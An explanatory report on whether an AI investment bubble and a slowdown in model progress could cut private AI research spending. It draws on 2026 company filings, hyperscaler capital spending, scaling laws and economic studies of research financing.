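# Could an AI Investment Bubble Shrink Private Research and Development if Progress Slows?

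## What counts as private AI research spending, and who pays for it?

Companies, rather than universities or governments, now do most of the research behind the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The leading models are trained by a small group of companies called frontier developers, which includes OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and a few others in the United States and China. Training a new model takes many thousands of specialised chips and some very highly paid staff. Frontier developers have paid for both with money from customers and from investors who expect AI to keep improving quickly.

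This dependence on investors raises the question of a bubble, a period when asset prices stand well above what the assets' likely future earnings justify. A capability plateau is a marked and lasting slowdown in how much new models improve. A gap between releases does not count as one, and neither does a test on which models already score near the maximum. If AI shares are in a bubble and AI then reaches a plateau, investors might decide that they had overpaid. Money would become harder to raise, and research might shrink, which could slow AI further.

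In an AI downturn, four things can fall: share prices, the construction of data centres (the buildings that house the computers), research spending, and the pace of AI progress. A fall in one does not always lead to a fall in the next. A company with plenty of cash can continue its research after its share price has halved. It can also stop building data centres and run more experiments in those it already has. If researchers find cheaper methods, progress can continue at the same pace on a smaller budget.

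### Capital spending and research spending

Private AI research spending is what companies spend on developing new models and methods. It includes researchers' pay, experiments and the training runs in which a model learns from data, but not the cost of running finished models for customers. Capital spending, or "capex", is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. News reports often use "AI spending" or "AI investment" for either kind of spending, and sometimes for the money that investors put into AI shares.

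Capital spending on AI can be much larger than the research cost it creates in the same year. In a hypothetical example, a company pays $10 billion for chips that it expects to last five years. The full $10 billion counts as capital spending in the year of purchase, but none of it is a research cost yet. Accountants then spread the price over the chips' working life as a yearly charge called depreciation, which here is $2 billion. If researchers use the chips 30% of the time and customers' requests take up the rest, $600 million of the yearly charge counts as a research cost. That amount changes if the company gives researchers more or less time on the chips.

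Adding cloud companies' capital spending to frontier developers' spending can count the same chips twice. If a cloud company buys chips and rents them to a developer, the cloud company records the purchase as capital spending and the developer records the rent, usually as "compute".

US accounting rules generally require a company to count research spending as an expense in the year it happens, even if the resulting model will earn money for years. A developer that doubles its research therefore immediately looks less profitable, while a cloud company that doubles its chip purchases sees most of the effect on its profits later.

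### The size of the boom in 2026

The largest cloud computing companies, known as hyperscalers, do most of the buying. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an October 2026 forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, for nine companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. TrendForce puts their combined capital spending at $957 billion in 2026, up 106% on the year before, which implies about $465 billion in 2025. It expects more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, having raised its growth forecast for that year from 50% to 60%.

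These totals are far too large to serve as a measure of AI research spending. Although TrendForce attributes their growth to AI, they cover all the long-lived assets the nine companies buy, including Amazon's warehouses and computers used for anything from training models to storing other companies' files.

The research and development expense that big American companies report is a better measure, but it mixes AI with unrelated research. In their annual reports for 2024, before the steepest part of the boom, Alphabet (Google's parent) reported about $49 billion and Meta about $44 billion. Microsoft reported about $30 billion for the financial year that ended in June 2024. Amazon's nearest equivalent is "technology and infrastructure", at about $89 billion, which also includes part of the cost of running its data centres. Besides AI, the four companies' totals cover search engines, office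 software, headsets and much else, and none of the companies published a separate figure for AI research.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is a cleaner example because it does little except AI. On October 26, 2026, it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. Revenue in the first six months of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were about $17 billion, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. The table uses the cost lines that Franzen (2026) took from the filing in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*; the last row is the remainder.

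| Cost, January to June 2026 | Amount | Share of operating expenses | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 53% | Research and serving customers |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion | 19% | Researchers and other staff |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | 19% | Winning and keeping customers |
| Everything else | about $1.7 billion | 10% | Other running costs |

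The lines group costs by what Anthropic bought, and research is spread across at least the first two. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, likewise says that the compute line covers more than customers' requests, so nobody can use it to work out what Anthropic earns on each request.

Assuming a wide range for research's share of compute and payroll still gives rough limits on its cost. If research took a third of the compute and half of the payroll, it cost about $4.6 billion in six months, leaving about $6 billion of compute for customers. If it took two thirds of the compute and the whole payroll, it cost about $9.1 billion, leaving about $3 billion for customers. Even $9.1 billion is about 2% of what the nine cloud companies would spend on capital in half a year at TrendForce's rate.

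Anthropic's net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, nearly five times its operating expenses. Most of this loss involved no cash payment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) lists the main item as a $72.388 billion charge for revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a start-up $100 with the right to take ten shares instead of repayment. While the shares are worth $10 each, the note is worth about $100. If they rise to $25, the note is worth about $250, and a company that carries the note at its current value must record the extra $150 as a loss, even though it has paid nothing. The other shareholders will own a smaller share of the company, but the loss takes no money from the research budget.

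Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, according to Sacra. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) confirms that the charge mainly reflects this increase. Franzen found another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments, and the two items together slightly exceed the net loss. If the valuation had fallen, the same rule would have produced a paper profit. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier developer spends, and it can look worst when investors are most enthusiastic.

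An amended prospectus of November 2 added third-quarter results. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but the operating result went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company attributing the change to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the quarter, more than in the whole first half, and the short-term contracts made up about half of that. The passage Rijo quotes does not specify whether the short-term compute was for research or for customers, and higher compute costs alone are not evidence that research grew.

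### How developers divide their compute

A frontier developer uses its chips in three main ways. Researchers run experiments, most of them small, to find out which methods work. The company then does a final training run to produce the model it releases. After that, it uses the chips to answer customers' requests, which is called inference.

The best-known breakdown, now dated, comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other runs that never became products, rather than for the final training runs of released models. The often-quoted cost of training a famous model therefore leaves out most of the research spending behind it.

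Figures for later years are less complete. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. They show costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, as did about 81% of the "cost of revenue", roughly the cost of serving customers. These figures don't separate spending on experiments from spending on final training runs.

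Anthropic's prospectus provides indirect evidence for 2026 because it includes the company's revenue per dollar of compute, whether that compute goes to research or to customers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that this figure was less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra puts it at $1.72 in the third quarter. A rise of that size would be expected if customers were using a growing share of the compute, but more efficient models or higher prices would also raise the ratio, so it is weak evidence of how compute is split between research and customers.

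Research spending is also getting harder to separate from spending on serving customers. Anthropic uses its own AI in research and development, including work on future models. A chip that runs Claude for an Anthropic researcher does the same job as one that runs Claude for a bank, but only the cost of the first belongs in research spending.

### The chain of money

Money reaches AI research through several hands:

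- Customers pay frontier developers to use their models. They also pay the hyperscalers for cloud services, software and advertising.
- Investors and lenders supply what customers do not. They buy shares in frontier developers, and they lend to hyperscalers and to neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.
- Frontier developers pay hyperscalers and neoclouds for compute, and pay their own researchers.
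- Hyperscalers and neoclouds pay chip makers, above all Nvidia, and the builders of data centres.

Some companies have several roles in the chain. Google trains its own models, sells Anthropic computing capacity and owns part of Anthropic. These roles can also change. Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, Tully notes, because its partners had bought the chips, which together with other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic now plans to buy some of that equipment itself, which will sharply raise its capital spending whether or not it does more research.

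The share of costs that investors cover varies widely among AI companies. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so customers covered about 38 cents of each dollar it spent and the rest had to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's customers covered about 96 cents in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's costs included research. The trade publication R&D World notes that the adjusted profit the company had projected for the second quarter, which leaves out pay in shares, was calculated after subtracting the cost of training models. Anthropic's operations also brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, though Franzen adds that the timing of bills and receipts helped.

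Anthropic still has most of the money that investors have given it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion on hand. On these figures, outside money serves less to fund current research than to back future commitments, including about $895 billion of contracts and leases, nearly all for compute. A developer in that position could pay its researchers for a long time after investors lost interest, provided that its customers stayed and the contracts did not use up the cash first.

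Customers are less certain to stay than one might infer from the growth figures. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and many customers have made no long-term commitment. Competition also pushes prices down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while AI models were still improving fast.

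## Why might slower progress make further research not worth its cost?

A developer could cut its research even if markets don't panic. It pays for a new model up front and recovers the money only if customers will pay enough for the improvement. When each model is only slightly better than the last, even a developer with billions in the bank may decide that the next one would earn too little to cover its cost.

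### What more compute buys

One common measure of a language model is its loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls fairly regularly as developers use more training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

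loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute and A is a constant. The floor is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, and the rest is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows. In language models α is often small, so a huge increase in compute can lower the loss only modestly.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimated that a language model's loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.054. The estimate came from experiments on models far smaller than today's and is now of historical interest. With the exponent rounded to 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and the next 11% cut takes another tenfold increase. If one such step costs $100 million, the next costs $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion. Halving the loss would take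 about a million times the compute.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The formula had no floor, so it treated all of the loss as reducible, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a later scaling law that includes a floor. On its figures, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, which implies an exponent of about 0.15 and a cut in reducible loss of about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. Better methods can also achieve the same gain with less compute, but with any given method, each equal proportional gain still takes more compute than the last.

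Customers pay for the work a model can do, however, not for lower loss, and a small fall in the error rate can make a large difference to that work. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right and fails at each step 1% of the time. It has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If the error rate halves, that length doubles to about 138 steps. Fogelson and colleagues use this reasoning to connect loss with the length of tasks that models complete. With their exponent, ten times the compute would make those tasks only about 40% longer, so a model that costs ten times as much to train recovers its cost only if customers value the extra length very highly.

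The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that better models are valuable enough to justify much higher spending. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the value of steady gains in intelligence rises so steeply that he saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. In a 2025 podcast interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that spending ten times as much might raise a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, and that a drug company would often say the better model was worth about ten times as much.

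Anthropic's revenue has grown at roughly the rate this would predict, from nothing at the start of 2023 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But some of that growth came from new products and from customers who were slow to adopt AI, so we can't tell how much came from better models. Both men also run companies that use the argument to raise money.

### A successor model as an investment

In a hypothetical example, a developer is deciding whether to spend $8 billion training a successor to its current model. That amount is realistic because R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, slightly above the earlier rough upper limit of $9.1 billion.

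The developer has to compare $8 billion now with income that arrives later. Money that arrives later is worth less than the same amount today, because the company could earn a return on today's money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10%, $1.10 in a year is worth $1 today.

The income that counts toward training a successor model is how much more the developer would earn with it than without it, after the cost of serving customers. Amodei told Collison that large companies would have enormous unused potential for AI even if models stopped improving. If he is right, a developer's sales could keep growing long after a plateau began, but those sales would come even without a successor, so they are no reason to train one.

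If progress is fast and the successor adds $8 billion a year for two years, the first year's income is worth $7.3 billion today and the second year's $6.6 billion. The total, $13.9 billion, is more than the training cost, so the developer trains the model. If progress is slow and the successor adds only $3 billion a year, the two years' income is worth $5.2 billion today, and training the model would lose $2.8 billion. The table covers complications that this example leaves out.

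| Case | Extra income per year | Years | Discount rate | Value today | Train for $8 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | $8 billion | 2 | 10% | $13.9 billion | Yes |
| Slow progress | $3 billion | 2 | 10% | $5.2 billion | No |
| Slow progress, longer model life | $3 billion | 4 | 10% | $9.5 billion | Yes |
| Longer life, dearer capital | $3 billion | 4 | 20% | $7.8 billion | No |
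| Slow progress, strong rival | $7 billion | 2 | 10% | $12.1 billion | Yes |
| Strong rival, quick copying | $7 billion | 1 | 10% | $6.4 billion | No |

Slower progress partly offsets its own effect on the return from research. A model goes out of date when a better one appears, so if better models appear less often, each one earns for longer. Four years of income at $3 billion a year are enough to justify the cost of a successor. They would not be enough if wary investors demanded a return of 20% instead of 10%, because most of the income now comes in later years, and a higher discount rate reduces the value of later income most.

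Rivalry can matter more than either. Suppose a developer would lose $4 billion a year to a competitor if it did not release a successor. The successor then brings in $3 billion a year of new income and protects $4 billion a year of existing income, so it is worth $12.1 billion. Economists call such research defensive. It can continue when progress is slow, and much of it may do very little for customers. Its value also depends on the successor staying ahead for a while. If competitors can match the successor within a year, it is worth only $6.4 billion, and the developer would do better to accept the loss of sales.

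In practice, the developer must decide before it knows whether progress has slowed. If it thinks the fast case has a one in three chance and the slow case two in three, the successor is worth about $8.1 billion on average, just enough to go ahead. A single disappointing model might therefore change very little, because the developer has to be fairly sure progress has slowed before cancelling makes sense.

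The developer can also train a smaller model. A model that costs $2 billion to train and adds $1.5 billion a year for two years is worth $2.6 billion after discounting, so a developer that rejects the $8 billion project may still approve this one. Its spending on new models would then fall by three quarters instead of stopping.

Diminishing returns limit research even in good times. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company already using half its compute for training would gain little by raising that share to 70%. With the exponent of about 0.15, the increase would cut the reducible loss by only 5%. Amodei thought the company might do better to serve more customers or hire better engineers.

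### Profitable models, loss-making companies

Amodei attributes the companies' losses to growth, which could explain why those losses have not already stopped research, even if it is barely worth its cost. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he told Patel.

His example for Collison used deliberately simple numbers. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a $1 billion successor, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on the next model. Leaving aside the cost of serving customers, each of the first two models earns twice what it cost. But the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, because each year it pays for a model ten times as expensive as the one it is selling.

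A comment on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes the same point with compute instead of money. If serving customers costs half of what they pay, a company can use half of its compute to serve them and earn enough to pay for the other half, which it uses for research. But suppose it will need three times as much compute next year, half of it for customers, and wants to use as much for research now as it will use for customers then. Research alone would take one and a half times all the compute it has today. If its compute needs stopped growing, research would take only the half that its revenue already covers.

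A developer that stopped training could therefore report much higher profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, after spending $9.74 billion on research. With the same revenue and no research, it would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion, though it could not have saved the whole amount because it had already signed contracts for much of its compute. OpenAI would have had less to gain, since it would still have lost about $6 billion in 2025 without any research. Its reported operating loss that year was $20.92 billion, according to capefearadvisors, and Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that it spent $15 billion on research and development.

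Sevilla and colleagues also tested the claim that each model makes money, using all of OpenAI's sales from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on compute to serve customers, which left $2 billion, or $500 million a month. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Earning that back at this rate would have taken ten months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and OpenAI replaced it after four.

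It looks as if fast progress made the model unprofitable and a slower race would have helped. But when Sevilla and colleagues also subtracted pay, marketing and administration, almost nothing was left of the $2 billion, and a model that makes no profit in four months will not repay its research by lasting for ten. Some of the research behind GPT-5 was also useful for later models, though.

Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic, at least, made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, after revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in three months. It was still training new models. Amodei had told Patel in February that a year like this was possible. Developers order compute a year or two ahead, so they make a profit when demand is higher than they expected, but customers then use chips that would have gone to researchers.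 If demand is disappointing, profits fall and researchers have spare chips.

A slowdown in sales could therefore give researchers more compute at first. It would also affect whether the next model is worth building. Suppose that $5 billion of the successor's $8 billion cost is compute that the developer has already ordered and cannot cancel, resell or put to better use. Dropping the model would then save only $3 billion, so the developer would gain by building it if it were worth $5.2 billion. Research that does not cover its full cost could continue until the contracts ran out.

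Amodei told Collison that the growth could end in two ways. Models might become so expensive that nobody could build larger ones, which would leave a big and very profitable business. Or models might stop improving, in which case the company would take a one-time loss on the last one and return to its earlier size. In his example, if the $10 billion model were no better than its predecessor, the company would still earn $2 billion a year and would need five years to earn back the $10 billion, again not counting the cost of serving customers.

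### Cheap imitators

Patel objected that those profits would not last. He said a developer that stopped training would make money for two months and then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model.

The pressure comes partly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the LessWrong essay, independent hosts charge about $3.48 per million tokens (fragments of words) written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, while the leading developers charge $12 to $25 for models that do somewhat better on tests. The essay concludes that the leading developers must be making a large profit on each request. One reply points out that their models are probably much bigger and may cost many times as much to run. If so, less of the price difference is profit, and the leading developers have less room to cut their prices.

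*AI Models Are the New Rebar*, a blog post, gives a more extreme case. On some tests, a small open model from the Qwen family matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 10 cents per million tokens read, compared with $3 for Sonnet. Results on selected tests do not show that customers could switch without noticing a difference, and many would pay extra for reliability or support. But prices for any fixed level of ability have fallen very quickly, by about tenfold a year according to Altman. At that rate, a company still selling the same ability a year later would need ten times the usage to keep its revenue.

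While progress is fast, developers stay ahead of imitators by selling something new. On a plateau they have nothing new to sell, and imitators have time to catch up. Fogelson and colleagues use computer chess as an extreme example. Beating the world champion once took IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer, and now a cheap phone can do it. Stronger chess programs still appear, but someone who only wants to beat a human doesn't need them.

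Amodei expects less erosion than this. He compared AI with cloud computing, where three or four companies earn reasonable profits because the market is so expensive to enter, and he thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. The comparison is weaker if progress plateaus, because a newcomer to cloud computing has to build data centres around the world, while a company selling an open-weight model can download it and rent the chips.

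The LessWrong essay distinguishes between one developer stopping alone, which loses it customers, and the whole industry stopping. If all developers stop, nobody has a better model to offer, so current models stay in use for longer and each can earn back its cost. In the example above, the $4 billion threat from a rival disappears and the successor is worth $5.2 billion again, so every developer is right not to train it. But a developer that secretly started again could then win customers from all the others. Without a shared shortage of money or an enforceable agreement, rivalry would probably keep research going past the point where it was profitable for the industry as a whole.

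According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus claims that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning that its AI does the work of improving its AI. A company selling shares has a reason to present its research as essential. But managers who believed the claim would be slow to cut research just because the last model had sold badly.

### When research grew as its returns fell

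Other industries have kept increasing their research for decades while getting less and less from each researcher. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) collects the best-known evidence. Its main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

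Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers. For chips, the rate of improvement stayed at about 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold, so productivity fell by a factor of 18. The pattern also appears across the 469 American companies they could follow for three decades, where research effort nearly quadrupled while sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of about nine.

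Chip companies put up with this because demand for better chips kept growing. Chip research was also a better investment than the 18-fold fall in its productivity suggests. Research productivity fell by only about 0.2% for every 1% that chips improved, while the equivalent fall for the whole American economy was more than 3%. Research productivity in chips fell so much mainly because the industry made so much progress. We therefore can't infer from rising research costs alone that companies are about to stop paying them.

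The evidence is biased towards industries and companies that kept going. Moore's Law is famous because it lasted so long. Bloom and colleagues' company data include only companies observed in at least two consecutive decades, and their main results leave out decades in which a company's output shrank. They got similar results when they relaxed the rule about shrinking output, but a company that gave up research after one bad decade would still tend to be missing. The study is good evidence that research can grow for a long time as its returns fall, but we can't use it to estimate how often companies give up instead.

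Economists also disagree about what has become harder. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, studied 45 years of patents by American companies. They found that patents per unit of research had risen, but that companies' growth had weakened after accounting for those patents. Defensive research might explain some of this, since two rivals can both produce plenty of new ideas and end up with the same customers as before. Bloom and colleagues also mention defensive research as a possible explanation for their own results. Whether ideas or growth became harder to find, companies paid for more research and got less growth from it.

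### Revenue per unit of compute

If progress slowed because it had become more expensive, and customers still badly wanted more of it, AI would follow the example of chips, and developers might spend more on research during a plateau than before it. Spending would be more likely to fall if customers no longer cared much about further improvement, or if extra spending no longer produced any.

Some customers will lose their reason to pay for better models sooner than others. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. Once nearly every batch is right, she has little reason to pay for a better model. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job, so a better model will always be worth more to him. A developer whose customers are mostly like the first engineer would run out of reasons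 to train new models long before one whose customers are mostly like the second, even if their models were equally good.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute can keep growing only if revenue grows quickly enough with it, and they therefore call revenue a "singularly important" measure of AI capabilities. The required growth rate is high. In Amodei's example, each model costs ten times as much as the last and earns ten times as much. If revenue grew only fivefold with each model, the third model would lose money. The $100 million model would still earn $200 million, but the $1 billion model would earn $1 billion and the $10 billion model would earn $5 billion.

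A developer's decision about its next model depends on what additional compute will earn, which can be much less than the average revenue per unit of compute. That average was healthy in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in *Revenue per megawatt*, estimated that a megawatt of compute costs a developer roughly $10 million to $15 million and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one.

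Anthropic's quarterly figures give a rough estimate of how much new revenue it gains for each additional dollar it spends on compute. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its revenue rose by about $6.9 billion and its compute costs by about $2.2 billion, a ratio of roughly $3.10 to $1. Between the second and third quarters, the gain fell to about $1.25 per dollar, based on the ratios and costs that Sacra reports. Much of that drop reflects the high price of the compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, and some of the new compute may have gone into models that had not yet earned anything. If the figure stayed near $1.25 after those contracts ended and the new models went on sale, Anthropic would have much less reason to keep expanding its training runs, even with $131 billion in the bank.

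## How would falling share prices and dearer credit reach research budgets?

A developer may be unable to fund its next model even if it believes the model will pay for itself. If revenue from customers doesn't cover the cost, the developer has to sell shares or borrow. Investors and lenders are warier of funding research than of funding most other company spending, and they become warier still when markets fall.

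### Why research is hard to finance from outside

Lenders are especially reluctant to fund research because its results are uncertain. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one in ten chance of bringing in $2 billion, but otherwise brings in nothing. On average it returns $200 million, twice its cost. A bank that lends the $100 million at 10% interest gets $110 million back one time in ten, or $11 million on average, so on average it loses most of its money. An investor who buys three quarters of the project for the same $100 million gets $1.5 billion one time in ten, or $150 million on average. Because lenders share the losses from failure but not the gains from success, money for uncertain research has to come mainly from shareholders.

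Companies can borrow much more easily to buy chips than to pay researchers, because chips are better collateral, property that a lender may seize and sell if the borrower doesn't repay. The lender could also rent the chips out, though they lose value quickly. Research leaves little to seize, because much of what a company learns from a failed training run is in the heads of its researchers, who can leave for a rival.

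Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that companies in 32 countries did more research where they had better access to stock markets. More developed credit markets made no difference to research, although they modestly increased spending on buildings and equipment.

Investors also know less than the company about how its research is going. Suppose half of the companies selling shares are worth $100 a share, half are worth $40, and only the companies know which is which. Investors will pay about $70, so the better companies lose $30 on every share they sell and may prefer to do less research than sell shares at that price. If those companies don't sell, investors have reason to offer even less. A company could prove its worth by publishing its results, but then competitors could use them. This problem would probably get worse if AI progress seemed to slow, because investors would struggle to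 tell one disappointing model from the start of a plateau, while the developer could look at its latest experiments.

Companies tend to spend their own money first, a pattern that Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen called a "financing hierarchy" in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*. According to *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, a survey of the evidence, even large established companies prefer to pay for research from internal funds, and they manage their cash so that they can.

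Falling share prices make external finance more expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the terms Anthropic set in November for its first public share sale: 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the top price, the sale would raise about $64 billion. At half that price, Anthropic would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. A lower share price also reduces the value of the shares AI companies give their staff, so a company may need to pay more cash to keep the same researchers.

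### Why companies try to keep research steady

Research spending doesn't follow every movement in share prices, because companies lose a lot by cutting it. Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, often to a competitor, and their replacements need time to become useful. Keeping a good team through a two-year slump can be cheaper than dismissing it and building another. A company that expects erratic funding can therefore raise more than it needs in good years and spend the surplus in bad ones.

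Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing*, followed listed American companies through the boom and bust in share issues between 1998 and 2002. Young companies built up cash during the boom and spent it on research during the bust. Brown and Petersen estimate that this reduced the swings in these companies' research spending by about 75%. Mature companies kept their research steady without drawing on cash reserves in this way.

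Research spending can therefore fall much later than share prices, and by much less. But a cash reserve only prevents a cut if funding recovers before the money runs out, and a plateau in AI capabilities might last longer than the reserve.

### Which research depends on investors

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied about 1,300 listed American companies in high-technology industries such as software, drugs and electronics from 1990 to 2004. They estimated how each company's research spending changed with its cash flow and share issues, after allowing for past research spending and sales. At young companies, which had been on the stock market for 15 years or less, research spending rose and fell with both. At mature companies, neither had a significant effect. The effect at young companies was large enough for changes in the supply of finance to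 explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s.

Better research prospects could have led investors to buy shares and companies to do more research, even if the money itself had no effect. The mature companies are evidence against this. They worked in the same industries and could use much the same scientific advances, yet their research did not rise and fall with their finances. New technology may still have favoured young companies, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out this explanation.

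By the same standard, OpenAI and Anthropic are young and Google and Microsoft are mature. Anthropic is unusual for a young company because it has large cash reserves and its revenue covers nearly all of its costs.

Credit, like share prices, can affect research budgets. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) studied about 13,000 French companies between 1994 and 2004. It classed companies as short of credit if they had failed to pay their suppliers, and tracked research's share of each company's investment as its sales rose and fell. In bad times, that share rose at companies with good credit but fell sharply at those short of credit. At the companies short of credit, it did not rise by as much in good times, so a slump could reduce their research for years. This happened only in industries that relied heavily on external finance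 or had few physical assets.

A company that fails to pay its suppliers may also be badly run or losing customers, so the study probably attributes some ordinary business trouble to a lack of credit. Its finding about companies with good credit is still useful for AI, because a hyperscaler that cut construction but not research would show the same rise in research's share.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, studied which kinds of research get funded in hot markets, when venture capital (money for young private companies) is plentiful. They compared some 12,000 American start-ups by how much venture capital was available when each was first funded. Those first funded in hot markets were less likely to reach the stock market, but those that did were valued more highly on their first day of trading and had more patents, which later patents cited more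 often. The same was true of start-ups backed by the most experienced investors, so an influx of investors who chose bad companies does not fully explain the pattern.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that plentiful money makes it cheaper to experiment. An early investor can put a small sum into an unusual idea and expect others to fund the next stage if it works. When money is scarce, nobody may be willing to fund that stage, so even a promising idea is a poor investment. An AI downturn could therefore end many of the most unusual projects while hardly changing total research spending.

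### The move to debt in 2026

Until recently, the hyperscalers' earnings were large enough to pay for most of their data centres, so lenders had little influence over these companies. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies, which are also taking on more debt.

The ECB's analysis reportedly found that most American hyperscalers had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on capital than their operations brought in. A company in that position has to make up the difference from its reserves, lenders or shareholders. The analysis also reportedly cited forecasts of about $5.5 trillion of capital spending by 2030. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports a higher forecast from the credit rating agency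 S&P, which expects six companies to spend more than $7 trillion from 2025 through 2030.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, measured this borrowing. 第一财经's Chinese summary of its report, *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), puts new debt for advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Over the same period, its share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies with good credit ratings rose from less than 6% to about 31%.

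Companies have also taken on debt-like obligations that do not yet appear as debt in their accounts. A hyperscaler signs a long lease on a data centre that another company will build, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the lease becomes a liability only when the hyperscaler starts using the building. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. A joint venture built it, and because the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the venture, Meta could keep the full debt off its balance sheet.

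The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of such commitments at eight companies, including Anthropic. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from company filings:

- purchase and supply contracts: $1.93 trillion
- leases that have not started: $1.14 trillion
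- guarantees of other companies' obligations: $115 billion

The total includes payments due decades from now at their full value and counts every guarantee at its maximum, so it isn't comparable with ordinary debt. But guarantees, which companies may never have to pay, are only about 4% of the total. The companies expect to spend most of the rest.

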